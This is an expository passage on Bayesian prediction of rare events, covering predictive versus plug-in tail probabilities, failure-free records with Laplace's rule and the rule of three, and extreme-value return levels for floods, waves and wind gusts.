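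The Student t prediction for normal data, with its n − 1 degrees of freedom, arises in nearly the same way. The posterior of 1/σ² is a gamma distribution, and the density of the next observation contains an exponential of 1/σ² times the squared distance from x̄. The integral therefore has the same form as before, with a squared distance where the exponential case had x. The result is

p(y | data) ∝ [1 + (y − x̄)² / ((n − 1)s²(1 + 1/n))]^(−n/2)

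The factor 1 + 1/n, which allows for uncertainty about the mean, only stretches the predictive t distribution. Uncertainty about σ matters far more for extremes because it changes how fast the tail falls. Far from x̄, the exceedance probability is roughly proportional to the distance from x̄ raised to the power −(n − 1).

The plug-in normal probability of a value more than five sample standard deviations above the sample mean is 0.0000003. With ten measurements, the predictive probability is 0.0005, about 1,800 times as high. With 50, it is 0.0000046, or 16 times as high. Four normal measurements would give a predictive distribution that is, apart from its scale, the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in the comparison above.

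Uncertainty about the tail exponent makes a heavy tail heavier. Suppose the probability of exceeding x times some threshold is x^(−a), and a is equally likely to be 2 or 4. At 100 times the threshold, the probability is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, which averages to about 1 in 20,000. Using the middle value, a = 3, gives 1 in a million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies the same reasoning to concentration, the share of a total that comes from its largest members. Even an unbiased estimate of the exponent leads to an underestimate of that share if the estimate is at all uncertain.

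### A probability outside its own credible interval

In the last row of the table, the predictive probability of a loss above $50 million is about 1.7 in 100 million. That is more than 400 times the upper limit of the 95% credible interval for the exceedance probability, which is about 4 in 100 billion.

The predictive probability and the upper credible limit cross at a loss of about $28 million, where both are between one and two in a million. Beyond that point the predictive probability is always above the interval, because it falls like a power of x, which is eventually slower than the exponential fall of the upper limit, e^(−0.48x). With a 99% interval, the crossing moves to about $47 million.

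The predictive probability of exceeding a threshold can lie outside the 95% credible interval for the exceedance probability. The interval covers the middle 95% of the exceedance probability's posterior distribution, while the predictive probability is the mean of that distribution. The mean of a very skewed distribution can lie outside its middle 95%. For example, a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected payout of $10, but a 95% interval for its payout contains only zero.

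At x = 50, the exceedance probability is e^(−50λ), so moderate uncertainty about λ spreads it over dozens of orders of magnitude and makes its posterior distribution highly skewed. The posterior probability that the true exceedance probability is below 1.7 in 100 million is 99.6%. If the insurer accepts its own prior and model, it should still assign a probability of 1.7 in 100 million to the next loss exceeding $50 million, because that is the posterior average. The average is dominated by the remaining 0.4% of the posterior, where such a loss is far more likely.

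Jewson and colleagues found such a crossing in 122 years of annual maximum temperatures recorded at De Bilt in the Netherlands. They fitted an extreme-value distribution with a warming trend, first by maximum likelihood with 90% confidence intervals and then by Bayesian prediction. At short return periods, the Bayesian probabilities were higher than the maximum likelihood ones but still inside the confidence intervals, while beyond about 1,500 years they were outside the intervals. As with the insurer, this happens because each confidence limit comes from extreme-value distributions with particular parameter values, and the predictive distribution has a heavier tail than any of them.

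The same skew makes such probabilities hard to simulate. About three quarters of the predictive probability at x = 50 comes from values of λ below 0.2, which have a posterior probability of only about 1 in 21,500. An analyst who averages e^(−50λ) over 10,000 draws from the posterior has a 63% chance of drawing no such value, in which case her estimate will usually be much too low. Her credible interval for λ would still look normal, so she would see no sign of the error in the output. The exact formula avoids this problem, but few realistic models have one.

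### When the effect is small

Parameter uncertainty matters little when the record is long and the level is not too extreme. In the exponential example, the ratio of the predictive to the plug-in probability is roughly e^(x²/2n), where x is the level as a multiple of the sample mean, provided x is much smaller than n. At ten times the mean, the exact ratio is 21.5 with 10 observations, 2.4 with 50, 1.6 with 100 and 1.05 with 1,000. Because x is squared, doubling the level requires about four times as much data to keep the ratio the same.

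With 50 observations, the level that has a 1% chance of being exceeded under the plug-in method has a 1.22% chance under the predictive distribution. This error is tolerable for many purposes and smaller than many errors that could come from choosing the wrong model.

The effect looks milder when measured in levels than in probabilities. Diebolt, Garrido and colleagues (2011) expand the exponential formula in *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling*. For the neutral prior, and in the notation used here, they find that the predictive level is approximately the plug-in level times 1 + ln(1/α)/(2n) when ln(1/α) is small compared with n. For the insurer's ten losses and α = 1%, the exact predictive level is $5.8 million, 27% higher than the plug-in level of $4.6 million. For α = one in a million, the levels are $29.8 million and $13.8 million,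 and the approximation is no longer close.

Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, start from the large-sample result that, in regular models, a predictive exceedance probability differs from the actual frequency of exceedance over repeated samples by a term of order 1/n, where n is the sample size. The prior affects that term, so the prior's influence fades as the record grows. But the result assumes that the probability level stays fixed as n increases. An error of order 1/n that is harmless for an event with a probability of 10% may exceed the entire probability of a one-in-a-million event. The result also requires that the range of possible observations not depend on the parameters. Extreme-value distributions with an unknown upper limit, which people use for these problems, violate this condition.

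### How prior knowledge can lower the tail

The far tail of the predictive distribution depends on a small part of the posterior, so information that rules out that part can greatly change the probability of an extreme loss. Suppose the insurer knows from the rest of the industry that the mean loss cannot exceed $3.3 million, which means λ cannot be below 0.3. Values below 0.3 have a posterior probability of only 0.1%, so excluding them hardly moves the 95% credible interval for λ. But it lowers the predictive probability of a loss above $10 million by 8%, and of a loss above $50 million by a factor of about 65.

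Prior knowledge can also work like extra data. Diebolt and colleagues describe the general case, in which the prior for λ is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and expert opinion determines the two numbers. Such a prior has the same effect as a earlier losses that add up to b, and the predictive exceedance probability becomes

P(Y > x | data) = (1 + x/(b + s))^(−(a + n))

If the insurer's knowledge is equivalent to 20 earlier losses with an average of $1 million, the predictive probability at x = 10 falls from 0.00098 to 0.00018. If those 20 losses averaged only $0.5 million, it falls to 0.0000052, about a ninth of the original plug-in value of 0.000045. Averaging over λ still raises the tail probability in this last case, to 17 times the value given by plugging in the posterior mean of λ, which is now 1.5. But the prior has raised that mean so much that the predictive probability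 is below the plug-in estimate from the ten losses alone.

Analysts sometimes restrict the prior because an unrestricted one gives an unusable answer. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009), for example, notes that the predicted mean of bank losses with an uncertain Pareto tail is infinite unless the prior excludes the heaviest tails.

Northrop and colleagues encountered this problem with wave heights in the Gulf of Mexico. They used physical ocean models to reconstruct 315 storm peaks from 1900 to 2005, measured as significant wave height, which is four times the standard deviation of the sea surface elevation over three hours. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter plays the same role as in the flood example, to the amounts by which peaks exceeded a threshold. When only the highest quarter of the peaks exceeded the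 threshold, the predictive distribution of the largest value had a median of 31.6 metres for 1,000 years and 56.7 metres for 10,000 years. Both medians are well above 20.63 metres, the highest significant wave height ever measured in any ocean.

The team traced these figures to the posterior probability of large positive shape parameters. With a threshold that left only 16 peaks, the posterior probability was 20% that the shape parameter was above 0.5 and 5% that it was above 1. Frequentist confidence intervals were also unrealistically wide, so the problem came from the shortage of data and not from the Bayesian method.

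Oceanographers told Northrop and colleagues that the largest value in 100 years had a median of about 15 metres, and that the median for 10,000 years was about 1.5 times as high. Northrop and colleagues doubled this ratio to 3, to discourage only very unrealistic values, and chose a prior for the shape parameter that centred on zero. This prior gave a 10% probability to shape values above 0.5, compared with 41% under their earlier prior. It eliminated the very unrealistic predictions at the highest thresholds, but changed little at a lower threshold, which kept the top 35% of the peaks, because the data there already contained enough information about the shape parameter.

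With only 16 peaks, however, the posterior for the shape was only slightly narrower than the prior, so the more believable forecasts came mainly from the oceanographers' judgement. Some engineers go further and assume a negative shape from the start, since wave heights must have some physical limit. Northrop and colleagues warn that this can make estimates of rare events unrealistically small. The limit may be far above the levels that matter for design, where a distribution with no limit may fit better.

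## Events that have not happened yet

Northrop and colleagues had few large storms in their data, but for many risks the record contains no events at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the examples of a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. The observed frequency of failure, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate, is then zero, but few people would conclude that failure is impossible.

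### What a clean record implies

The usual model treats each use of a system as a trial that either fails or succeeds. Every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and the trials are independent once p is fixed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, describe this as a common model for failures and give a single trip by an autonomous vehicle as a possible example of a trial.

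If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Analysts usually combine this likelihood with a beta prior, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying the two adds n to the second exponent, so the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n. The prior therefore acts like data from a + b earlier trials, of which a failed.

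With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, and all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. After 100 trials without a failure, the posterior density is 101(1 − p)¹⁰⁰, and two numbers follow from it:

- The probability that the next trial fails is the posterior mean of p, which is 1/102, or 0.98%.
- The 95% upper credible limit for p is the value u that solves (1 − u)¹⁰¹ = 0.05, which is about 2.9%.

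The 1/102 follows from Laplace's rule of succession. Under a uniform prior, an event that has occurred r times in n trials has a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of occurring in the next trial.

The upper limit is close to the frequentist "rule of three", which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence limit after n trials without an event. The rule works because (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no events in n trials, is about 5% when p = 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30.

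The upper limit is useful for claims about the failure rate. For example, a regulator who wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 3% of uses fail could approve this system. Predicting the next trial, or calculating anything that depends on that prediction, requires the posterior mean. An analyst who gives the upper limit of 2.9% as the probability that the next trial fails overstates that probability threefold under her own assumptions.

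A deliberately high estimate of the rate of an event that has not happened yet can make a related risk look too small. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About one baby in 250,000 had the disorder, and the test detected 99.9% of cases. To find the probability that Casey was ill, her father and his colleagues also needed the test's false-positive rate, but no false positive had ever occurred. The rule of three gives a rate of 3/13,000, which makes the probability of illness less than 2%, while a rate of zero makes illness certain. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior from medical experts, which gave a posterior mean of 1/14,000 for the false-positive rate and a 5.3% probability of illness. The "conservative" rate from the rule of three would therefore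 have understated the parents' reason to worry by a factor of about three.

Upper limits also become more pessimistic when analysts combine them, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with 100 clean trials and its own unknown failure rate. Adding the ten upper limits gives 0.29 expected failures per use. The sum of the posterior means is 0.098, and if the ten rates are independent, the 95% upper limit for their sum is about 0.15.

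### What a band around one probability can mean

The probability that a single future trial fails depends only on the posterior mean of p, as with the six-metre wall. An analyst who knew that p was exactly 1/102 would give the next trial the same probability of failure as an analyst who had only the 100 clean trials.

A band around that probability can still show how far it would move with new data. If the next trial fails, Laplace's rule nearly doubles the probability, from 1/102 (0.98%) to 2/103 (1.94%). An analyst who has seen 97 failures in 10,000 trials also starts from 0.98%, but one more failure would raise her estimate only to 0.99%.

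In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) recommends reporting a precise probability along with how much the forecaster would expect it to change with more thought or evidence. In one of his examples, the estimate is 0.37, and an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two. Replacing 0.37 with "fairly unlikely" would discard information without telling the reader how firm the estimate is.

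In the beta model, the analyst can calculate this. After another 100 trials with k failures, her probability will be (k + 1)/202. She can be 97% sure that k will be 4 or less, so she should expect to end up somewhere between 0.5% and 2.5%. The average of the possible new values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, is exactly 1/102. If it were anything else, she should change her probability now. (Whether a decision should depend on the band as well as the single probability is a separate dispute.)

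### Many trials that share one rate

The width of the posterior does matter for predicting several trials together, because they all share the same unknown p. The probability of no failure in the next m trials, after n clean ones, is

∫ (1 − p)ᵐ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For n = m = 100, the probability of no failures is 101/201, so the probability of at least one is 100/201, or about 50%. If the analyst instead fixes the rate at its mean of 1/102, she gets 1 − (101/102)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

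The number of failures in the next m trials has a beta-binomial distribution, which is the binomial distribution averaged over a beta posterior. The table compares it with the binomial distribution for a fixed rate.

| Failures in the next 100 trials | Rate unknown | Rate fixed at 1/102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37% |
| At least 1 | 50% | 63% |
| At least 2 | 25% | 26% |
| At least 3 | 12% | 7.6% |
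| At least 5 | 2.9% | 0.32% |
| At least 10 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 16 million |

Both columns have the same expected number of failures, 0.98. But when the rate is unknown, zero failures and many failures are both more likely. If p is very small, all 100 trials will probably succeed, and if it is 4%, several will probably fail. A manager who uses the fixed rate for a fleet of identical machines will be far too confident that ten will never fail at once.

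Some people have extended the rule of three to this problem by taking 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a second experiment of the same size. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that 3 is a limit for the expected number of events, not the actual number. They use the predictive distribution to propose a "Rule of Four" instead. Their rule also holds under the table's assumptions, where the probability of at most three failures is 94%, just short of the target, and the probability of at most four is 97%.

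### When the mean rate is a safe simplification

Many engineers put the mean failure rate into their calculations as if it were the true rate. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, worked out when this is safe. If all that is known about p is its mean q, the probability of surviving t trials without a failure satisfies

(1 − q)ᵗ ≤ P(no failure in t trials) ≤ 1 − q

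The lower bound is the probability of no failures when the rate is fixed at q, and it follows from Jensen's inequality because (1 − p)ᵗ is convex in p. Uncertainty about p therefore lowers the probability of at least one failure if the mean stays the same. For 100 trials with q = 1/102, the bounds are 37% and 99%, and the uniform prior gives 50%.

The upper bound applies to a system that either never fails or fails every time. The first Ariane 5 rocket resembled the second case, because a design fault made the loss of its first flight certain. Strigini and Wright compare a system whose failure rate is known to be 1 in 10,000 with one whose mean failure rate is 1 in 100 but which almost certainly either never fails or always fails. The first has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 trials. The second has a chance close to 99%, even though its mean failure rate is a hundred times higher.

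Using the mean failure rate is thus a cautious choice when one failure would be catastrophic and would end the system's use. Some risk analysts exaggerate the uncertainty in a failure rate "to be conservative", but widening the distribution without changing its mean typically makes a system look more likely to survive.

The guarantee does not cover the number of failures. As the table shows, a fixed rate greatly understates the chance of five or more. The guarantee can also fail for systems with several uncertain rates. Suppose a system has a main pump and a backup, fails only if both pumps fail, and each pump has a mean failure rate of 1%. Multiplying the means gives a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. But if the pumps come from the same factory, and their rates are equally likely to be both zero or both 2%, the probability is half of 0.02², or 2 in 10,000. Strigini and Wright prove that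 for a pair of this kind, the mean is guaranteed to be pessimistic only when the system is very unreliable, which makes the guarantee useless for most applications.

An analyst who treats the mean as certain also cannot learn from experience. She would still put the failure rate at 1/102 after another thousand trials without a failure, whereas Laplace's rule would lower it to 1/1,102.

### How much the prior matters

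Statisticians regard several priors as neutral, including the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior, which is the beta distribution with a = b = ½. After 100 clean trials, Jeffreys' prior gives a next-trial failure probability of 1/202, about half of Laplace's figure. It also lowers the 95% upper limit from 2.9% to 1.9%, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 trials from 50% to 29%.

More clean trials do not reduce the relative difference between the two priors' answers. With no failures, the next-trial probability is a/(a + b + n), which for large n is nearly proportional to a. After a million clean trials, Jeffreys' prior will therefore give about half the uniform prior's answer, although both answers will be tiny. Failures bring the answers closer together. After ten failures in 1,000 trials, the next-trial probability is 1.05% under Jeffreys' prior and 1.10% under the uniform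 prior.

Smaller values of a put more of the prior near 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.1, the next-trial probability after 100 clean trials is about 1 in 1,000. In the limit a = b = 0, the prior is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p. The area under this curve is infinite near p = 0, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution and gives neither a prediction nor a credible interval.

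Tuyl and colleagues prefer the uniform prior to the other neutral candidates. Winkler and colleagues argue that none of them is neutral here, because each gives a probability of one half to failure rates above 50%. They recommend basing the prior on what is already known, and illustrate this with a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its risk, twelve times the old agent's risk.

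One suggested prior for the new agent is a beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. Its mean is 0.15%, equal to the old risk, and it gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, none of whom reacted, the probability that the next patient reacts is 0.022%, and the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%.

That is a sevenfold fall based on weak evidence, since even at the old agent's risk there was a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. The cause is the tiny value of a, which implies that, before anyone had tried the new agent, the odds were roughly even that its risk was below two in a billion. Few radiologists would believe that. A beta prior with the same mean but a = 1 gives the next patient a 0.12% probability of a reaction, more than five times as high. Expert knowledge helps, but an analyst whose data contain no events also has to check what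 her prior implies about very small rates, because the data will not correct it.

### Objections to Laplace's rule

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. People have ridiculed this ever since because nobody's confidence in the sunrise comes from counting mornings, but Laplace's figure was for a person who knows only the count. As Zabell (1989) notes in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace added at once that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. Similarly, an engineer who understands why a dam should hold should not use the rule as if she knew only the count.

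A more serious complaint is that the uniform prior gives any event a probability of one half before the first trial. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic even odds. In 1924 the English logician W. E. Johnson extended the rule to t equally likely kinds of outcome. If one kind has occurred m times in n trials, the probability that it occurs next is (m + 1)/(n + t). With ten kinds, the probability of a given outcome is 1/10 instead of 1/2 before the first trial, and 1/110 instead of 1/102 after 100 trials without it. The starting value still depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Zabell concludes that equal probabilities require a judgement and cannot come from logic alone.

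Laplace's rule also implies that nothing is completely safe. If a factory tests 100 of its 1,000 valves and all of them work, the rule gives a probability of only 101/1,001, or about 10%, that the whole batch works. With the same 100 tests, this probability approaches zero as the batch grows. Jeffreys wrote that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". One reply is to accept the result, as the mathematician Augustus De Morgan did in 1838, because no finite experience can show that something will continue forever.

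The other reply is to change the prior. A uniform prior gives zero probability to p being exactly 0, so no amount of data can make "it never fails" believable. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe the alternative that the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. He allowed a separate prior probability that exceptions never occur. If that probability is one half, and the other half is spread evenly over all values of p, then after n clean trials the probability that failure is impossible is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The next trial can fail only if failure is possible, so its probability of failing is

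1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)²

After 100 trials without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 102 chance of failure on the next trial. If we instead assign a 50% prior probability to failure being impossible and spread the rest uniformly over the possible failure rates, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,400, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 trials falls from 50% to 0.5%. Even a 10% prior probability that failure is impossible lowers the chance of failure on the next trial to about 1 in 1,250.

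This prior suits a mathematical conjecture, which may have no exceptions. Strigini and Wright think it is also plausible for very simple software, which may contain no faults at all. The prior would be hard to defend for a flood wall, because a high enough flood will go over any wall.

Critics have also questioned whether real events resemble repeated draws from an urn. The philosopher John Norton points out that Laplace assumed each sunrise was independent of the others. Johnson and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti replaced the urn with a weaker condition, exchangeability, meaning that the analyst considers every ordering of the same results equally probable. This assumption is easier to examine, but it can still be false. A part that wears out is more likely to fail late than early, and a hundred successful tests of a flood gate in calm weather may be poor evidence of how it will behave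 in a storm surge.

In reliability engineering, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative limits after failure-free testing that allow for an assessor's doubts about whether the tests were independent. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) covers systems that face a different mix of demands in service than in testing.

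## Summaries of a return level and how they differ

Engineers who design against wind, waves and floods usually have a record of measured sizes, not just a count of failures. They fit an extreme-value distribution to this record and extrapolate to sizes that nobody has recorded. A Bayesian fit gives a posterior distribution for the T-year return level, but a design needs a single number. Engineers can summarize the posterior in several ways, which can give very different numbers for long return periods.

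### The two extreme-value distributions

The flood examples used the generalised extreme-value (GEV) distribution for yearly maxima. *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (Sharkey and Winter, 2017) sets out the limit theorem that justifies this choice. If the largest of n independent draws from some distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, and that limit is not just a single point, then it must be a GEV. The distribution of the individual draws affects only the GEV's parameters. A yearly maximum is the largest of many hourly or daily values, so a GEV should fit it approximately.

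Keeping one value per year wastes data, because the second-worst storm of a bad year may be worse than anything in a quiet year. Many analysts instead choose a high threshold u and model the amount by which observations exceed it. For a high enough threshold, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto (GP) distribution:

P(X − u > x | X > u) = (1 + ξx/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σᵤ depends on the threshold, but ξ is the same shape parameter as in the GEV. The analyst also has to estimate how often observations exceed the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the GP distribution may not fit, and if it is too high, few observations remain.

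The shape parameter gives three kinds of tail:

- If ξ is negative, there is an upper limit at u − σᵤ/ξ, which no observation can exceed.
- If ξ is zero, the GP formula becomes e^(−x/σᵤ), so the tail is exponential.
- If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. The exceedance probability eventually falls like x^(−1/ξ), and the variance is infinite if ξ is at least 1/2.

To see how much this matters, let k be the expected number of observations above the threshold in T years. For long return periods, the T-year return level is then

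u + (σᵤ/ξ)(k^ξ − 1)

or u + σᵤ ln k when ξ is zero. The table applies this formula to an invented site with a threshold of 5 metres, a scale of 1 metre and an average of one exceedance of the threshold per year.

| Shape ξ | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.0 m | 8.7 m | 9.2 m | 10 m |
| 0 | 9.6 m | 11.9 m | 14.2 m | none |
| 0.2 | 12.6 m | 19.9 m | 31.5 m | none |

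When ξ is zero, each tenfold increase in the return period adds 2.3 metres to the return level. Successive tenfold increases add less and less when ξ is negative, and more and more when it is positive.

Estimates of ξ from real data often fall on both sides of zero. *Uncertainties in return values from extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold* (Jonathan, Randell and colleagues) lists published values for ocean wave heights at the peak of a storm, which range from −0.4 to −0.1 in the northern North Sea, −0.1 to 0.1 in the South China Sea and −0.1 to 0.05 in the Gulf of Mexico.

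### Five answers to one question

Reports of "the" T-year level may contain any of these:

- The plug-in estimate is the level at a single central estimate of the parameters θ.
- The posterior mean is the average of the level over the posterior.
- The posterior mode is the value at which the posterior density of the level is highest.
- The upper credible limit is the top of a credible interval for the level, usually the 95% interval.
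- The predictive return level is the level whose exceedance probability under the predictive distribution is 1/T.

All five have simple formulas for the insurer with ten losses that average $1 million. The table shows the amount, in millions of dollars, that the next loss should exceed with the probability in the first column.

| Probability | Mode | Plug-in | Mean | Predictive | Upper 95% limit |
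|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| 1 in a million | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 29.8 | 28.8 |

The mode, plug-in estimate, mean and upper credible limit stay in the same proportion in every row. The predictive level grows faster and exceeds the upper credible limit by the last row.

### Computing the predictive return level

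Extreme-value models rarely have a simple formula for the predictive level, but an analyst who has a sample of parameter values from the posterior can compute it in three steps:

1. Pick a candidate level z and calculate F(z; θ), the probability that a yearly maximum stays at or below z, for each of the m sampled parameter values θ₁, …, θₘ.
2. Average these m probabilities.
3. Adjust z until the average equals 1 − 1/T.

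In symbols, the predictive return level is the z that solves

(1/m) Σ F(z; θⱼ) = 1 − 1/T

The average can only rise as z rises, so a computer finds the solution quickly. This method also needs no simulated observations, which helps at long return periods because very few simulated maxima would reach the level.

To compute the posterior mean from the same sample, the analyst solves for the T-year level under each θⱼ and then averages the levels. For the predictive level, she averages the probabilities first and then solves once.

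The order matters a great deal in the earlier flood example, where the shape parameter was equally likely to be −0.2, 0 or 0.2 and the corresponding 10,000-year levels were 5.1, 7.6 and 16.3 metres. The posterior mean of these levels is 9.7 metres, while the predictive level is 13.2 metres. At 13.2 metres, the two lighter tails contribute almost nothing to the average exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. The heaviest tail has only a third of the posterior probability, so its own exceedance probability there must be about 3 in 10,000. Under the predictive distribution, 9.7 metres has a return period of only about 2,000 years.

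### Wind gusts at two English sites

Fawcett and Green (2018), in *Bayesian posterior predictive return levels for environmental extremes*, compared these summaries on real and simulated data. Their main example uses the highest gust in each hour from 2003 to 2012 at Yeovilton in south-west England. Ten years is a short record for estimating return levels, since the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends that nuclear sites withstand the 10,000-year event.

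Strong gusts in neighbouring hours usually come from the same storm, so they are not independent. Fawcett and Green kept all the gusts above a threshold and modelled the dependence between consecutive hours. They fitted a separate GP distribution for each calendar month, with a prior based on winds at a nearby site. The table gives their results in knots.

| Return period | Mode | Mean | Predictive | 95% credible interval |
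|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 51.0 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 47.9 to 56.4 |
| 50 years | 55.8 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 51.4 to 64.9 |
| 200 years | 60.2 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 54.1 to 72.7 |
| 1,000 years | 62.5 | 66.4 | 70.5 | 56.9 to 82.2 |
| 10,000 years | 67.4 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 60.3 to 96.8 |

At 10,000 years the predictive level is 9.2 knots above the posterior mean. Wind pressure rises with the square of speed, so a structure built for the predictive level has to withstand about 27% more pressure than one built for the posterior mean. Interpolating in the predictive column suggests a predictive return period of roughly 2,000 years for the posterior mean of the 10,000-year gust (73.5 knots) and roughly 500 years for its mode (67.4 knots).

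At Yeovilton the predictive level stays inside the credible interval throughout. At Bradfield, in the Peak District of central England, the predictive 1,000-year gust is 147.3 knots, above the 95% credible interval of 117.6 to 140.3 knots for the 1,000-year level. As with the insurer's rarest losses, a small part of the posterior with very heavy tails can cause this.

The predictive level at Bradfield is also above the upper limit at 10 years (104.4 knots against 98.9), but not at 50 or 200 years. The 10-year result is harder to believe, because a 10-year level should need little extrapolation. The published table also gives a lower limit of 95.0 knots for 10 years and 94.1 for 50 years. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because the 50-year level is higher than the 10-year level for any given parameters, so its lower limit should be higher too.

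### A simulation with known answers

Fawcett and Green compared the summaries on hourly data simulated from processes they had chosen, because nobody knows the true 10,000-year gust in real data. For each process they generated a reference series of 100,000 years to serve as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 separate 50-year records, computed a posterior for each, and calculated from it the mean, mode, upper 95% credible limit and predictive level for return periods from 10 to 10,000 years. For each of these levels they counted the share of yearly maxima in the reference series that exceeded it, a share that should be 0.1% for a 1,000-year level.

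They repeated this with shape parameters from −0.4 to 0.3, three thresholds, and several kinds and strengths of dependence between neighbouring hours. They give the fullest results for a shape parameter of −0.4, which gives the distribution a short tail with an upper limit.

- **Posterior mean.** At 10 years it did about as well as the predictive level at best. At longer return periods it was usually too low, so yearly maxima exceeded it too often. In two cases with a shape of 0.1, its error at 10,000 years was about five times that of the predictive level.
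- **Posterior mode.** This was the worst choice for short tails, with levels far too low and the most variation between records. For much heavier tails it did better than the mean and the upper limit.
- **Upper credible limit.** It was often too high, especially at short return periods.
- **Predictive level.** In most cases its exceedance frequency was closest to the intended one, and it varied less between records than the mean or the mode.

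The upper limit did best when neighbouring hours were strongly dependent. The posterior mean and, to a lesser extent, the predictive level were then too low, and the extra height of the upper limit offset this error. The Yeovilton gusts are about as strongly dependent, so for a nuclear site with similar winds, this simulation supports using the upper limit rather than the predictive level at 10,000 years. But the upper limit is not built to match a frequency of 1/T, so its success in one setting is a poor reason to trust it in another. It became less accurate as tails became heavier, while the predictive level's accuracy stayed about the same.

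The predictive level was the best of the four, but it was still inaccurate. With moderate dependence and a shape of −0.4, yearly maxima exceeded the predictive 1,000-year level 0.48% of the time on average, nearly five times the intended 0.1%. The root mean squared error was 1.87 percentage points, far larger than the average, so a minority of records must have produced levels that were much too low. A prior based on a second record from the same process reduced this error to 1.34 points but left the average almost unchanged.

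The 10,000-year results are also less certain than the others, because a reference series of 100,000 years should contain only about ten maxima above the true 10,000-year level.

The ranking mostly stayed the same when Fawcett and Green deliberately made the analysis worse. They fitted the wrong kind of dependence, used priors from dissimilar records, and kept only the highest value from each cluster of extremes, which is a common way to avoid dependence. Keeping only the highest values made every summary less accurate, but the predictive level was still closer to the true return level than the mean or the mode. They recommend the predictive level as the best single figure to give practitioners, who they have found struggle to use an estimate with an interval.

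### The right level or the right frequency

Jonathan and colleagues instead judge that the average of the return levels, which they treat as the equivalent of the posterior mean, is probably the best summary overall. In their simulations with 100 observations, this average was within 5% of the truth for most shapes. The predictive 100-year level was around 20% too high for shapes near −0.1, and for shapes below −0.2 it was above the true upper limit of the distribution.

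Part of the disagreement is about whether a summary should get the level right on average or get the frequency of exceedance right. For the insurer, the plug-in estimate of the 1-in-100 loss is 4.6 times the average of the ten recorded losses. Over many repeated records this estimate is correct on average, because the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, but the next loss exceeds it 2.3% of the time instead of 1%. The predictive level is 5.8 times the sample average. It is 27% too high on average, but the next loss exceeds it exactly 1% of the time. The exact match depends on the prior 1/λ, a right Haar prior. No multiple of the sample average can get both the level and the frequency right, because underestimating the level raises the chance of exceedance more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

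An engineer who has promised a 1% yearly failure rate needs a level that is exceeded at that rate, and on that criterion the two teams largely agree. Jonathan and colleagues also found that the predictive level did best on exceedance probability in their smallest samples, at least for shape parameters from −0.4 to −0.1. It did badly when they compared the logarithms of the probabilities. On that scale, a level that nothing can exceed counts as an infinite error, even though it is a safe level to design for, if possibly a wasteful one.

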